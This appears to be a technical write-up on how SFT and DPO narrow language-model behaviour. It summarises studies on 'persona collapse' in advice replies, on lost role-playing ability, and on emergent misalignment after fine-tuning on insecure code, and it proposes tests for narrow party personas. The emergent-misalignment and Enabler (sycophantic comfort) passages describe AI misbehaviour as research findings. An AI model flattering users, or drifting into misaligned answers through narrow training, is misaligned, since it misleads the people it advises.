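An assistant can also lose variety in how it treats different people. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, sorted replies to people seeking advice into five "personas", which here means the approach of a single reply:

- Healer comforts and Stoic challenges, and both help the person to face the situation and make a choice.
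- Enabler comforts without doing so, and Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.
- Technician gives neutral, practical help.

Human replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit had an effective number of approaches of 3.87. The figure was between 1.01 and 1.45 for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which gave Healer replies more than 91% of the time.

Most of the increase in Healer replies came from SFT. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, their share rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after SFT and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% in the finished assistant. Healer replies increased after training according to all three LLM judges, but overall variety fell according to only one.

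Kumar and colleagues first tried SFT on the human replies. This raised Olmo's effective number of approaches from 2.3 to more than 4, about the human level, but the advice became worse, which a variety score alone would not have shown. Where the human reply was Stoic, 57–68% of the trained models' replies were Doomer. Human raters ranked these models above the original assistant only about a quarter of the time.

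Their fix has the model write replies that follow the approach people took. They reconstructed a rationale for each human reply and had Olmo write six candidates, three of them guided by that rationale. They then trained on the candidate whose approach was closest to the human reply, using either SFT or DPO, with a more distant candidate as the rejected answer for DPO. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the quality of the advice without reference to the human reply. For scoring, they replaced Enabler and Doomer targets with Healer and Stoic.

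| Training | Approach matches the target | Challenges the person when warranted |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32.6% | 39.5% |
| DPO | 29.8% | 21.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 40.7% | 51.0% |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 33.0% |

DPO moved the model less than SFT did, but even the best version missed the target approach more often than it matched it.

Some gains may also depend on the judge. In a check without training, Gemma 4 31B picked the best of 64 replies, and Qwen3.5 27B scored the same picks. By Qwen's scores, the improvement in approach was only 28% as large as by Gemma's, and the improvement in quality was 56% as large. Choosing the highest of 64 scores favours replies that the first judge overrates, so a smaller improvement under the second judge is expected. In a training run that rewarded quality, the gain was almost the same under both judges, with 0.38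 points by Gemma's scores and 0.41 by Qwen's.

In a blinded comparison, 159 people ranked the best version above the original assistant 56% of the time for longer-term help and about half the time for immediate appeal. They also rated its advice slightly more harmful, but the LLM judges had rated it less harmful.

### The ability to play other roles

A model may lose some of its ability to imitate other people before persona training. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three pretrained models with their assistant versions. In many of the tasks, the model had to learn from examples in the prompt, for instance to predict a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. The assistants were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, they were better in eight of 24 comparisons and worse in two. The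 study covers assistant training as a whole, so DPO's share of the loss is unknown.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested what further SFT does to a model's other roles. Their models answered 30 questions about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. They calculated two measures:

- Susceptibility is how much the characters' average answers differ from each other. It is the standard deviation across characters, averaged over the questions.
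- Robustness is how steady a character's answers are when the question is repeated. It is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeats.

SFT on insecure code reduced robustness by an average of 75% across four models. SFT on secure code also reduced it, by 60%, so most of the instability did not require harmful data. Robustness is the reciprocal of how much repeated answers vary, so answers varied about 4 times as much as before after training on insecure code and about 2.5 times as much after training on secure code.

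After training on secure code, most unstable answers moved by a single point, whereas insecure code more often caused larger jumps. Insecure code also raised susceptibility by an average of 70%, but this reflected characters choosing extreme answers more often rather than becoming more distinct. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code.

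In a second experiment on two Qwen models, robustness fell by 38–47% after SFT on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and by 26% after SFT on good medical advice. These losses are smaller than those from SFT on code, but the learning rate was one-twentieth of the rate used for the Qwen models in the first experiment, so the difference doesn't show that code is more damaging than advice.

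None of the four models trained on insecure code lost a detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the problem. The study did not use DPO or train a party or a character, but its results are a good reason to test other roles after training a persona, and to compare any losses with those from the same amount of harmless training.

### When narrowness is the goal

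A party persona is meant to be narrow. If a party's manifesto promises a rent freeze, a persona that sometimes opposes one is wrong, and its effective number of positions on that issue should be 1.

That reply is convincing for a party's official positions. It doesn't justify repeating the same argument every time, and it doesn't apply to a persona that stands in for voters.

| Type of narrowing | When it is the goal | When it is damage | Test |
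|---|---|---|---|
| Less varied answers | The party has one official position | The persona also repeats one argument or example | Collect 30 answers per question and count positions and arguments separately |
| One view replaces supporters' range of views | The persona speaks for the party | The persona simulates the party's voters | Compare the shares of its answers with a survey of supporters |
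| Weaker at other roles | The model only ever plays this persona | The same weights must also play an opponent, a mediator or the ordinary assistant | Ask for other roles with the adapter loaded, and measure susceptibility and robustness |

The starting model, prompted to play the persona, should take the same tests for comparison.

The survey comparison should use the share of the group that gave each answer, not just the most common answer. On Zhao and colleagues' measure, a persona that always gave its group's most common answer would get a perfect score even if only 30% of the group had chosen that answer. DPO's higher score than SFT on this measure therefore doesn't show that DPO better represents a group's range of views.

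A weakness at other roles matters less if the developer can switch the persona off. To test whether unloading the adapter does this, they can run the same prompts in new conversations with the adapter unloaded and compare the log-probabilities with the starting model's, which should match to within rounding error. If they don't, another adapter may still be loaded, or the developer may have changed the main weights, for instance by merging the adapter into them.

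Passing this test shows that the narrowing is reversible, but the persona is just as narrow whenever its adapter is loaded. Unloading the adapter may also remove more training than the developer wants. Van Mulders and colleagues used DPO to continue training the adapter from their SFT stage, so unloading it removes the effects of both stages. To undo only the DPO, a developer needs a copy of the adapter saved before that stage.
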